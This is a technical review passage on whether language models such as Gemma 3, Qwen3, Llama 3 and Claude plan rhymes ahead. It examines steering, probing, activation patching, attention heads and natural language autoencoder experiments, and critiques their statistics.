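Maar and colleagues reason that if an earlier position held no planning representation for a later one, changing the earlier position would not predictably alter the later output. The prompt about Aunt Sally is a counterexample. If a researcher replaces the first "Sally" with "Mary", the model should complete the second "Aunt" with "Mary". It doesn't need to have planned the name in advance, because it can copy the name at that point.

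The results look much like the effects of editing the input. If the change acts like a different input word, the model should rhyme with that word about as often as with any other, and most of the models did. The change should also work in early layers, before the model has had much chance to compute a rhyme. When Ma and Rui patched "night" over "dark" in the first layer, the new line ended in "a strange and eerie light".

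Maar and colleagues ruled out the possibility that steering works only by swapping a final token shared by one rhyme family for that of another. In Gemma 2, 72 per cent of the rhyme words are single tokens, as are 67 per cent in Gemma 3 and 51 per cent in Llama 3 and Qwen3. The words that the models split don't always share a final token either. Gemma 2, for example, divides "flair" into "fla" and "ir" but "glare" into "g" and "lare". The results barely changed when the researchers kept only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model. The vector therefore seems to represent something that the words of a family share, presumably their sound, but a late lookup would retrieve the same thing.

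### Refilling the last word

The regeneration test is more informative because it measures whether the rest of the line has changed too. In one of the paper's examples, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". A researcher then deletes the first line and the word "trick", and the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing "brick".

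The sense of the line suggests "storm" or "season". If the model nevertheless writes "trick" or another "-ick" word unusually often, the earlier words must have been leading towards that rhyme. In this case they don't seem to lead there very well. A version steered towards "-ain" reads "And stood for years, enduring wind and rain", and once "rain" is gone, "enduring wind and" leaves the model few other options. (Neither "-ick" nor "-ain" is among the ten families in the main data, so this couplet only illustrates the method.)

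Some families will appear by chance, so the researchers also measured how often the refilled word belonged to a family other than the one the line was written for. Suppose there were only two families, with these invented results:

| Line written for | Refilled with an "-ight" word | Refilled with an "-ake" word |
|---|---|---|
| "-ight" | 30% | 2% |
| "-ake" | 6% | 12% |

The regeneration rate is the average of 30 and 12 per cent, which is 21 per cent, and the chance level is the average of 2 and 6 per cent, which is 4 per cent. In this example, "-ight" words are more common than "-ake" words overall. That raises both averages, so a common rhyme can't create the gap between them by itself.

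Maar and colleagues also scored every couplet, including those that didn't rhyme. If they had kept only the couplets that rhymed, even a model that never prepared its rhymes might have scored above chance, because lines that happened to lead towards a rhyme would have been more likely to end in one.

Every model scored above chance without steering, though a shared topic could explain some of this. Steering is a better test of the rhyme because it leaves the first line unchanged. The steered lines led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to the original one. In Gemma 3 27B, the rates for individual rhyme families were also close. The first line is removed before the model refills the gap, so steering can affect the result only through the words already written. In the earlier Qwen3 test, the researchers kept steering while the model refilled the gap, and steered lines had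 no comparable advantage.

The steering vector can still carry topic as well as sound, because an average over lines ending in "boat", "coat" and "throat" contains some of the meaning of those words. If steering towards "-oat" moved the poem to the sea, the line could end in "boat" even though the model hadn't planned a rhyme. Using many different words per rhyme family weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. A useful control would be a vector built from words about the sea that don't rhyme with "boat".

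If topic is not the main cause, the regeneration test rules out the simplest version of late lookup. Under that version, editing "brick" would change only the last word, and the refilled word would belong to the new family no more often than chance. But the test doesn't show that the model had chosen a rhyme by the line break. The model could look back at "brick" halfway through line two and then choose "wind and" instead of "every". Qwen3's near-end-of-line features, which trigger a look back a few tokens before the line ends, would allow roughly this.

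### When the second line begins to change

To find out how early the rhyme affects the wording, Maar and colleagues compared the models' predictions with and without steering at each token of the second line. They counted the positions where steering changed the most likely next token, and those where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities was above 1.

KL divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. It is zero when the predictions are identical. With natural logarithms, it would be about 1 if the model had been certain of one word and steering cut that word's probability to 37 per cent.

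In one couplet that the researchers steered from "-ee" to "-ight", Gemma 3 27B began its second line with "Now". After that word, steering changed the most likely next word from "it" to "all", though the divergence stayed below 1. At a comma later in the line, the most likely next word changed again and the divergence rose above 1. The first change comes too early to be explained by a rhyme lookup that starts only near the end of the line. But "all" doesn't necessarily prepare for an "-ight" rhyme better than "it" does, and a change of topic would also affect the beginning of the line.

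An early effect doesn't seem to improve the rhymes either. Across all the data, the researchers' measures of planning increase with rhyming ability. But among cases where a model rhymed reliably, how early the predictions changed was largely unrelated to how well it rhymed. In some lines, a suitable rhyme word even appeared before the line would naturally have ended.

### The newline token in two Gemma models

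Steering at the newline token largely avoids the problem of editing the input, because the first rhyme word stays intact. Its effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. It appeared in the middle layers and was somewhat weaker than the effect at the last word. When Ma and Rui repeated the experiment, newline steering in Gemma 3 27B succeeded 85 to 95 per cent of the time across layers 30 to 40, so the result doesn't depend on a single layer. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because Qwen3 32B, the largest model in the set, shows no clear effect.

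Gemma 2 9B also shows signs of the rhyme at the newline token without steering. One sparse autoencoder feature in layer 20 is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active on the newline token after the first line of an "-ight" couplet, but not on the one after the second line, where no rhyme is due. Maar and colleagues found this pattern consistently in a sample of 100 couplets.

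Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for "-ight" words, but it is about as active on the newline token as on words from a different rhyme family. This fits the steering results, since steering at that token can't change Llama's rhymes. The comparison covers only one feature in each model, but it suggests that Gemma 2 9B carries the sound of the first rhyme word forward to the line break.

Steering with the Gemma feature can also change the rhyme. Maar and colleagues gave the model a first line ending in "weep" and steered at the newline token with the difference between the output vectors of the "-ight" feature and an "-eep" feature. The second line ended in an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. One was "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night", which leads naturally to its last word. This result comes from a single first line, and the researchers had to tune the steering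 strength.

In an experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the researchers added no vector and instead blocked attention to the first rhyme word, the newline token or both while the model wrote its couplets. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked but still rhymed and planned well when only one was, although the regeneration rate was highest when it could attend to both.

The model can therefore get the rhyme from the newline token when it can't read the first rhyme word directly. This requires the newline token to have had access to that word, so the block presumably applied only to tokens in the second line. The result also means that the newline token isn't essential, because the model can get most of the same information from the first rhyme word. Newline steering may be weaker because, as Maar and colleagues suggest, some information travels straight from the original word to the second line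 and bypasses the steered token.

### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

To see how the rhyme reaches the second line, Maar and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at the newline token in layer 27. They identified two attention heads that read from the steering vector, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31.

Both heads attend only to the first rhyme word and the newline token. They do so throughout the second line, but they substantially affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn the information from the heads into predictions of particular words.

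The researchers tested the two heads at points where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. They ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from the steered run. They then subtracted the score of the original ending's first word from that of the steered ending's first word, so a positive difference favours the steered version.

| First rhyme word | Second line so far | Steered ending | Original ending | Unsteered | Two heads patched | Steered | Effect recovered |
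|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | And stood for years, enduring | sun and rain | every trick | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | Now he's laid upon the floor, | quite sick | in vain | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | Soaring above | bathed in golden light | where true joy will sing | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | Echoing whispers of legends, though the | the ages they sing | day and the night | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

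In the first couplet, steering raises the difference from −2.6 to 5.48, an increase of 8.08. Patching the two heads raises it to 4.61, an increase of 7.21, which is 89 per cent as much. A difference of d makes one word e<sup>d</sup> times as likely as the other, so "every" is about 13 times as likely as "sun" without steering, and "sun" is about 100 times as likely as "every" with the two heads patched.

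The heads don't always change which continuation is more likely. In the last couplet, they recover two thirds of the effect, but the original continuation is still nearly three times as likely as the steered one. The rest of the effect must come through other paths in the model.

This is some of the best evidence for backward planning in an open model, because the words being compared aren't part of the rhyme. "Sun" becomes more likely than "every" two words before "rain", and "bathed" becomes more likely than "where" three words before "light". Looking up a rhyme only at the last word can't explain either change, and the researchers trace most of the effect to heads that attend to the end of line one.

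The four couplets are still a small, selective sample. Maar and colleagues chose points where steering had a large effect around the middle of the second line, so the sample can't show how often the model prepares its rhymes. The experiment also traces the effect of an added vector. When the model writes normally, it might get more of the rhyme directly from the first rhyme word, since the heads attend to both that word and the newline token.

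### A rhyme family or a particular word

Switching rhyme families can't show whether the model has chosen a word by the newline or only a sound, so Maar and colleagues also tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme with each other. If the newline token holds only a sound, steering there should not switch one word for the other.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets for each word, with first lines that strongly suggested it. The researchers sampled 500 second lines for each first line and kept only the first lines that led to the intended word at least 80 per cent of the time, which left a handful for each word. They computed steering vectors from these at the newline token and tested them on the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

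Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. These figures are presumably percentage points, and if so, both changes are too large to be sampling error with 500 lines per condition. However, steering towards a different word had much less effect in Gemma 2 9B than steering towards a different rhyme family, as the carried-sound hypothesis would predict. The larger effect in Gemma 3 27B suggests that its newline token can hold information more specific than a sound.

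That something need not be a word. First lines that strongly suggest "night" probably describe darkness, so their average may represent a dark scene that makes "night" the natural ending. The weak result in Gemma 2 9B is also uncertain, because a vector estimated from a handful of lines may be poor. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models and might work better in one like Claude 3.5 Haiku. This remains a guess because the evidence covers only one test line and two models.

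### Is the mechanism universal?

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism" present in models with as few as one billion parameters. They also found that in all 23 models, steering at the end of a question could change both the noun in the answer and the "a" or "an" before it.

For rhyme, the claim is broader than the evidence. Steering at the first rhyme word worked in every model in this sample, but any model that can rhyme should pass that test. The regeneration results are better evidence, because they suggest that the first rhyme word influences some of the words leading up to the second in every model. But only two of the 12 sizes show evidence that the newline token plays a causal role. Maar and colleagues note that the positions involved differ between models. Their definition of forward planning requires only an earlier representation of some property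 of the later word, not necessarily at the newline token, and the sound of "brick" already qualifies.

The case is weakest for the smallest models, which also show the faintest signs of planning. If a model's ordinary lines lead to their rhymes only slightly more often than chance, its steered lines can match that rate without showing much preparation. A modest influence of topic could explain both rates.

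The sample of 23 models is also less varied than it may appear. Eleven of the 12 sizes appear twice, as base and instruction-tuned versions, and all the models come from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The tuned versions generally score higher on the planning measures, and Maar and colleagues suggest that the further training may boost planning. But tuned models also rhyme more consistently, and the regeneration rate counts couplets in which the model never produced a rhyme, so the base models may score lower partly because they attempt fewer rhymes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare both versions on first lines that they rhyme equally often.

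## Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3: probes and patching at the line break

Steering at the newline token strongly affected the rhyme in only two of the 12 model sizes that Maar and colleagues tested. The other models might hold no information about the rhyme at that token, or they might hold it without using it. To distinguish these possibilities, Ma and Rui of Stanford University ran both linear probes and activation patching on 14 models: six sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma 3 and four of Llama 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They presented the study at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

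The probes detected rhyme information at the newline token in the largest model of each family. But when Ma and Rui patched that token, only Gemma 3 27B changed its rhyme.

### A probe for every layer and position

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets on varied topics. Ma and Rui removed the second lines and had each model write its own, taking the most likely token at each step, while they recorded the activations. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe uses the activations from one layer at one token position to predict the last word of the model's second line. One score is how often that word is among the probe's top five predictions, and another is how often the prediction rhymes according to a pronouncing dictionary.

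Probes at the last word of line one and at the newline token did far better than probes at the words of line two. To check whether this was special to couplets, Ma and Rui repeated the procedure on 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The models continued each passage, and the probes predicted tokens at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. In every layer of the three models tested, the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a baseline that uses only word frequency.

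In the couplets, the second rhyme word comes eight tokens after the newline token on average, yet the probes could often predict it. The comparison with ordinary passages slightly favors couplets, because anyone who sees "fright" at the end of a line can guess that "night" may follow, while an ordinary passage may contain no such clue to the word eight tokens ahead.

A comparison within the couplets is more informative. For each model, Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate the probe at the newline token was than the probe at the first word of line two, and reported the largest gap over all layers. If information about "fright" simply spread to every later token, the gap should be close to zero. In Gemma 3, it rises from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap is not clearly different from zero, but it is clearly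 positive in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

The start of the Gemma trend is uncertain. With 200 test couplets, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies can reach 0.05, and picking the layer with the largest gap tends to select one where chance widened the gap. Together, these two effects could explain much of a gap of 0.11, but not one of 0.38.

Better rhyming may partly explain why probes do better on larger models. Small models often end the second line with a word that doesn't rhyme, so knowing the first rhyme word does little to help predict the second. As models rhyme more reliably, any probe that can detect the first rhyme word, such as "fright", should get better at predicting the second. Comparing model families is even harder because Qwen3 and Llama 3 split more rhyme words into several tokens than Gemma 3 does, so their probes may more often have had to predict a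 fragment.

### Guessing the usual partner

A probe could score well by learning the rhymes itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the training couplets have "fright" at the end of line one, and that the model ended 12 of the second lines with "night", five with "light" and three with "sight". A probe that detects only "fright" can learn to rank the three words in that order. On new "fright" couplets, its top prediction will be right about 60 per cent of the time, and the right word will nearly always be among its top five.

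The models always took the most likely token, which makes this shortcut easier because the first line then determines the second rhyme word. A probe that could identify the first line could therefore predict that word even if the model didn't choose it until the end of the second line.

The probes are also large enough to memorise pairs of words. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens and the 27B model has 5,376 activations per position, so each of its probes has about 1.4 billion weights, fitted to 1,000 examples. Training doesn't teach a probe to predict words that never ended a training couplet, so its predictions are in effect limited to the rhyme words in the training set. This favours memorised pairs such as "fright" and "night".

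Results at the last word of line one suggest that probes do take the shortcut. Probe accuracy there peaks in early layers, which Ma and Rui attribute to the identity of the first rhyme word. A model has had little chance to work out a rhyme by those layers, so the probe itself is probably making most of the connection between the two words. The same could happen at the newline token if attention heads have copied "fright" there.

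A stricter test would use couplets that share a first rhyme word but end differently. If a probe at the newline token could predict whether a "fright" couplet would end in "night" or "light", it would have to be using information beyond the word "fright". Even then, that information might just be the subject of the line. Ma and Rui don't report this test, so the probes show where the models keep information relevant to the rhyme, but not whether any model has selected a word.

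### Putting "fear" into the "fright" line

Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts for activation patching. The prompts in each pair differ only in the last word of line one.

| Original word | Replacement | Start of line two, already in the prompt | How a patched model finished the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| doom | dread | when suddenly they | heard a creaking bed |
| bliss | joy | until they all | became a toy |
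| dark | night | and then she | saw a strange and eerie light |
| grief | pain | as though the | sky had lost its rain |
| fright | fear | and hoped that | someone would appear |

This test has an advantage over steering with averages because the words in each pair are close in meaning. A poem about fright is also about fear, so a change of topic is unlikely to explain why a patched line ends in "appear".

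To test the newline token in the last pair, Ma and Rui left "fright" in the text and replaced only the newline activations with those from the "fear" prompt, one layer at a time. For each layer, they had the model finish the line 20 times and counted the endings that rhymed with "fear".

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline token produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of lines at layer 33, the best layer. In every other model, patching that token had almost no effect at any layer. Ma and Rui also patched all layers at once, with these results:

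| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word of line one | New rhyme after patching the newline token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
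| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the last word at every layer is almost the same as changing the prompt, so the middle column gives a rough ceiling for each model. For Gemma 3 27B the ceiling is 85 per cent, and the newline patch reaches about four fifths of that even though "fright" is still in the text.

The probing and patching results differ most in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Both models have a clear probe advantage at the newline token, but replacing everything stored there changes the rhyme in only 1 or 2 per cent of lines. In Qwen3, this agrees with the circuit Hanna and Ameisen traced, in which the model attends back to the end of line one when line two is nearly finished.

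For control patches, which used zeros or an unrelated sentence, the confidence intervals reached no higher than 17 per cent at any layer. Real patches peaked at 96 per cent in Gemma 3 27B and 90 per cent in Qwen3 32B on the "fright" prompt. Ma and Rui ran these controls only at the last word of line one. Their absence at the newline matters less than it might seem, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to make it rhyme with "fear" in particular.

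Steering gave similar results. Ma and Rui computed their vectors from 100 first lines in each of ten rhyme families, and tested them on 20 further lines for each pair of families. Steering at the newline token succeeded 85 to 95 per cent of the time in Gemma 3 27B but had no measurable effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, although steering at the last word worked well in those two models. The rates in Gemma may be higher than with patching because Ma and Rui multiplied their vectors by 1.5, whereas patching inserts activations without scaling them.

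### The shift near layer 30

Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time shows where the newline token begins to affect the rhyme. In the early layers, patching the last word of line one changes the rhyme, but patching the newline token doesn't. Near layer 30 of 62, in what Ma and Rui call a handoff, the effect of patching the last word drops sharply and the effect of patching the newline token rises.

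The order of the layers explains the pattern. Suppose that attention heads copy the rhyme from "fright" to the newline token at about layer 30. If a researcher puts "fear" activations into the newline token at layer 10, the heads will still copy in "fright" 20 layers later and restore the original rhyme. At layer 33 the copying is over, so the inserted rhyme stays. If the researcher patches the "fright" token instead, the heads will copy a change made at layer 10, but a change at layer 40 comes too late.

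In any transformer, patching the last word must stop working by the top layer, because no attention heads remain above it to read the change. In Gemma 3 27B, however, it stops working halfway up the stack, just as patching the newline token starts to work. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word works throughout the layers that Ma and Rui describe, and patching the newline token never does.

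### Five heads between "fright" and the line break

To find the heads responsible, Ma and Rui first patched heads one at a time at the newline token in layers 27 to 45. They replaced each head's output with its output from the "fear" prompt and left everything else unchanged. Patching any single head had no measurable effect.

They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the newline token to the last word of line one. Three heads attend almost entirely to that word: head 4 in layer 30, with a weight of about 0.99, and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28, with about 0.97 and 0.95. Next are head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28. Patching the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect, but patching all five together produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

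A sudden jump like this is expected if the heads back each other up. Suppose five heads contribute equally to the rhyme. If a researcher switches two of them to "fear", the other three still push the model toward "fright", and it keeps its original rhyme nearly every time. Switching a third would put the majority behind "fear". The real heads evidently don't contribute equally, since switching three was not enough, but the same reasoning explains why single heads appear to do nothing. Counting only finished rhymes also hides small effects. Comparing the scores of candidate words, as Maar and colleagues did for two heads in Gemma 2 9B, might have shown each head's contribution.

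Ma and Rui next used two-stage path patching, which tests one particular route through the network. In this case the route runs from the last word of line one, through the chosen heads, to the newline token and on to the output. For the "fright" prompt it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt with the activations at "fright" replaced by those for "fear". Record what each candidate head writes to the newline token.
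2. Run the original prompt again with "fright" intact. At the newline token, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with the recorded ones, then let the model finish the line.

In the second run, the only information about "fear" that enters the model is what those heads had carried to the newline token. With the five heads, 57 per cent of lines took the new rhyme. Replacing the whole vector at the newline token had produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of lines, so the five heads recover about 90 per cent of that effect. Neither randomly chosen heads nor a control set based on the comma recovered any of it.

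The 90 per cent figure is uncertain. The two prompts differ in only one word, so any difference in the heads' outputs comes from that word, and path patching should give nearly the same result as patching the five heads directly. The rates were 57 and 46 per cent, a difference that probably reflects the small sample more than the method. The 90 per cent is also a ratio of two uncertain numbers, each the highest in its own series of tests, and its confidence interval extends beyond 100 per cent.

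Using more than five heads didn't help. The rate stayed between 44 and 57 per cent with six to nine heads, and was 47 per cent with ten and 32 per cent with 15. Ma and Rui take the peak at five as a sign that the mechanism is small and well defined. The jump between three and five heads supports this better than the later decline does, because the intervals are too wide to tell whether five heads work better than seven.

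Patching MLP layers at the newline token never produced the new rhyme, which suggests that the rhyme information there mostly arrives already formed from the end of line one. If MLP layers at that token turned the sound of "fear" into a candidate such as "appear", and that candidate decided the ending, we might expect patching their outputs to make some lines end in "appear". The result isn't conclusive, because the attention heads were still passing "fright" to the same token and could have outweighed the MLP layers. MLP layers at later positions may also turn the rhyme into specific words, as they do in Gemma 2 9B.

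The heads could carry a sound, the word "fear" or an ending already chosen at the last word of line one. The patches move all of this information together, so they can't show which of these the heads carry. Steering between "night" and "light" gave a hint that the newline token in Gemma 3 27B may hold more than a sound, but the patches don't add to that evidence.

### A comma in the way

Qwen3 and Llama 3 encode the comma and the line break as a single token, so the token that Ma and Rui patch in these models comes directly after the rhyme word. Gemma 3 encodes them as separate tokens.

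| Position | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 and Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the newline token | fright | of |
| One before | comma | fright |
| Newline token | line break | comma and line break |
| One after | and | and |

Perhaps a token that stands only for a line break is a better place to store a rhyme than a comma, because a line break after verse is nearly always followed by another line, while a comma can appear anywhere in a sentence. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the comma has almost no effect, so the model treats the two tokens differently.

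Two observations suggest that tokenisation isn't the main reason for the difference between families. The line break is also a separate token in the smaller Gemma 3 models, but patching it changes nothing, so a separate token isn't enough for patching to work. The first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no comma before the line break, so Qwen3 and Llama 3 should also have a separate newline token there, but steering at the line break still had no pronounced effect in those models.

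Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B but shows no newline effect, which is further evidence that size isn't the explanation either. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma's architecture or its training is responsible.

### How much five pairs can show

The 63 per cent comes from 100 lines, 20 sampled from each of only five prompts. The rate for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the choice of words. Ma and Rui allow for this by repeatedly drawing five pairs at random from their five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average. This gives a 95 per cent interval from 48 to 78 per cent.

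With so few pairs, even that interval is probably too narrow. Drawing five pairs from five with replacement can produce only 126 different combinations, all made up of couplets Ma and Rui already had. A t-interval, the usual choice for a very small sample, would run from roughly 40 to nearly 90 per cent. Even the low end is far from zero, and steering experiments showed the same effect with much more data, so there is good evidence that the effect exists in Gemma 3 27B, though its size is still uncertain.

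The near-zero results are also uncertain. For some Qwen3 models, the interval for the newline token reaches 21 per cent, and three of them produced the new rhyme in 7 per cent of lines when Ma and Rui patched every layer. All seven of those lines could come from a single pair. Qwen3 could still have a weak newline effect, but it would be much smaller than the one in Gemma 3 27B. For Llama 3, the interval reaches only 9 per cent.

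Ma and Rui estimate that patching needs one to two orders of magnitude less data than steering. This let them cover many models and layers. Their five prompt pairs cover only five new rhymes. More pairs would have required more data, but would also have shown whether the same five heads are used for every rhyme family.

In the full list of pairs, every prompt already contains the first three words of line two, such as "and hoped that". This is another limitation, because the model can't change those words to suit a new ending, and any early effect of the patch on the wording is lost. In the printed examples, the rhyme comes six to nine words after the line break, so the model writes between half and two thirds of the line itself. Ma and Rui score only the last word of the line, so their experiment can show forward planning for a rhyme but isn't designed to detect backward planning.

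Because the opening words were fixed, Ma and Rui could also patch the positions after the newline token. Even when they replaced every layer at one of these positions, no line took the new rhyme. So no single opening word carries the rhyme the way the newline token does in Gemma 3 27B.

All five printed endings come from patches at the last word of line one, in layer 10 or below. None shows what Gemma 3 27B wrote after a patch at the newline token. Examples of those lines would help show whether they lead naturally to "appear" or force the word into a sentence that was leading up to "night".

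### Does the model read what it stores?

Ma and Rui suggest steering the five heads or using causal scrubbing to test whether Gemma 3 27B also uses the newline representation when it writes without intervention. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with others that should make no difference if a proposed explanation is correct.

Their own results partly answer this. When they patch the last word of line one above layer 30 in Gemma 3 27B with activations from "fear", the model usually keeps the rhyme for "fright". This patch inserts nothing at the newline token. The model must be getting the original rhyme from somewhere other than the patched position, and the newline token is the obvious candidate, because patching the comma or any one of the opening words has little or no effect. However, several later words might have picked up the rhyme from "fright" in lower layers and hold it jointly.

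The attention experiment by Maar and colleagues suggests the same thing, because Gemma 3 27B still rhymed when it couldn't attend to the last word of line one. But blocking attention is also an intervention, and a model might use the newline token only because attention to the word is blocked.

The negative results are ambiguous in the same way. Patching the newline token in Qwen3 32B leaves the first rhyme word, "fright", in the text. Later heads may not attend to the newline token, or they may attend to it but give more weight to "fright". Blocking attention to "fright" would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model stopped rhyming, the information that the probe finds at the line break would be useless to it. If it still rhymed, the newline token would be a backup that patching had failed to reveal. Maar and colleagues ran this test only on Gemma 3 27B.

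## Claude Opus 4.6: reading the planned word as text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a method that needs no replacement model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the newline token mentioned rabbits repeatedly. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, then steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions. The couplet's ending changed about half the time.

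### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer writes the description, and the activation reconstructor reads it. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers take an activation **h** from one layer of the original model at one token. For Opus 4.6, they used a layer two thirds of the way up.
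2. They insert **h** into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, where the vector for a word would normally go. The prompt asks for four or five snippets of text that describe the vector.
3. The verbalizer writes a description.
4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced **h**, reads the description and outputs a vector **ĥ**.
5. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖².

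The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to accurate reconstructions.

The researchers measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstructions and 0 for a system that always outputs the average activation. If outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.2, the fraction is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

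This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would use at that point to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start alone usually explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and a later penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The verbalizer therefore learns from the start to write about what might come next, whether or not the original model has planned it.

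### Thirteen rabbits at the line break

Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with the same "starving rabbit" line as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description of the newline token mentions rabbits 13 times and "habit" twice. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same two words at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description also suggests continuations such as "He was a hungry rabbit" and "For that is the habit of a rabbit".

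Much of the rest of the description is invented. It quotes "Can you fix this poem?" and "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", neither of which is in the prompt. It also gives "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, but the line ends in "grab it". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading descriptions for their themes and checking the findings by other methods.

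The theme here is rabbits, but in the description the rabbit is often the poem's subject, a character who steals carrots. The carrot could explain the rabbit without any rhyme, but it wouldn't explain "habit".

### Swapping the rabbit for a mouse

To test whether the description had picked up something the model uses, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors. Their difference, **Δ**, should represent the change from rabbit to mouse, because whatever the two descriptions share, including the white jacket, should largely cancel out. The researchers then steered Opus 4.6 at the newline token only:

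**h** → **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

The number α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, which is a large change.

At that strength and above, no lines ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, and one line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a success rate of roughly 50 per cent. Even with strong steering, fewer than 80 per cent of lines ended in either word, partly because some were incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

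*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the model as ending on "mouse" about half the time. That is probably too high, because if the two words were equally common and together made up less than 80 per cent of endings, "mouse" accounted for less than about 40 per cent.

The researchers also replaced the whole newline activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse" when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning.

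The Haiku result appears in only one sentence of an appendix, without a success rate, but it is useful support for the 2025 finding. The experiment changes the ending in the same model without using transcoder features or freezing attention. However, it relies on the earlier work for the choice of layer and uses the same couplet.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weaker results in Opus 4.6. The plan may matter most at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may rebuild it imperfectly. Work on other models makes the first and last of these plausible:

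- Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied versions of Qwen3 8B that had learned to keep a word secret. For six of the words, a verbalizer trained on layer 24 revealed the secret more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer.
- *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a post about the autoencoder for Gemma 3 12B, reports that whitespace and punctuation are hard to reconstruct, probably because a model could be representing many different things at such tokens. The newline token belongs to this group.

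Imperfect reconstruction would also explain why steering worked in Opus 4.6 but replacement failed. Steering keeps the original activation and adds to it, whereas replacement discards everything the description left out.

### A word, a sound or a topic

For the carrot couplet, this result counts against pure late lookup and favours the early-word hypothesis, since the two words named in the edited description became the most common endings. But "mouse" and "house" rhyme, so a model that stored only an "-ouse" sound and the topic of cheese might well write "mouse" too. Replacing "rabbit" and "habit" with two words that don't rhyme with each other would have separated the hypotheses better.

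Neither new word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit, like the "green" injections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, can't show how the model chooses a rhyme. The edit also gives little evidence of backward planning. "Ferocious" replaced "starving" before the new ending, but either adjective could describe either animal.

The researchers raise a more basic problem. Because "mouse" appears in the edited text, steering may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, as seems to have happened in the line about a mouse in a cat's house. Steering at other positions, as in the original sweep, would have helped test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report doing this for the couplet.

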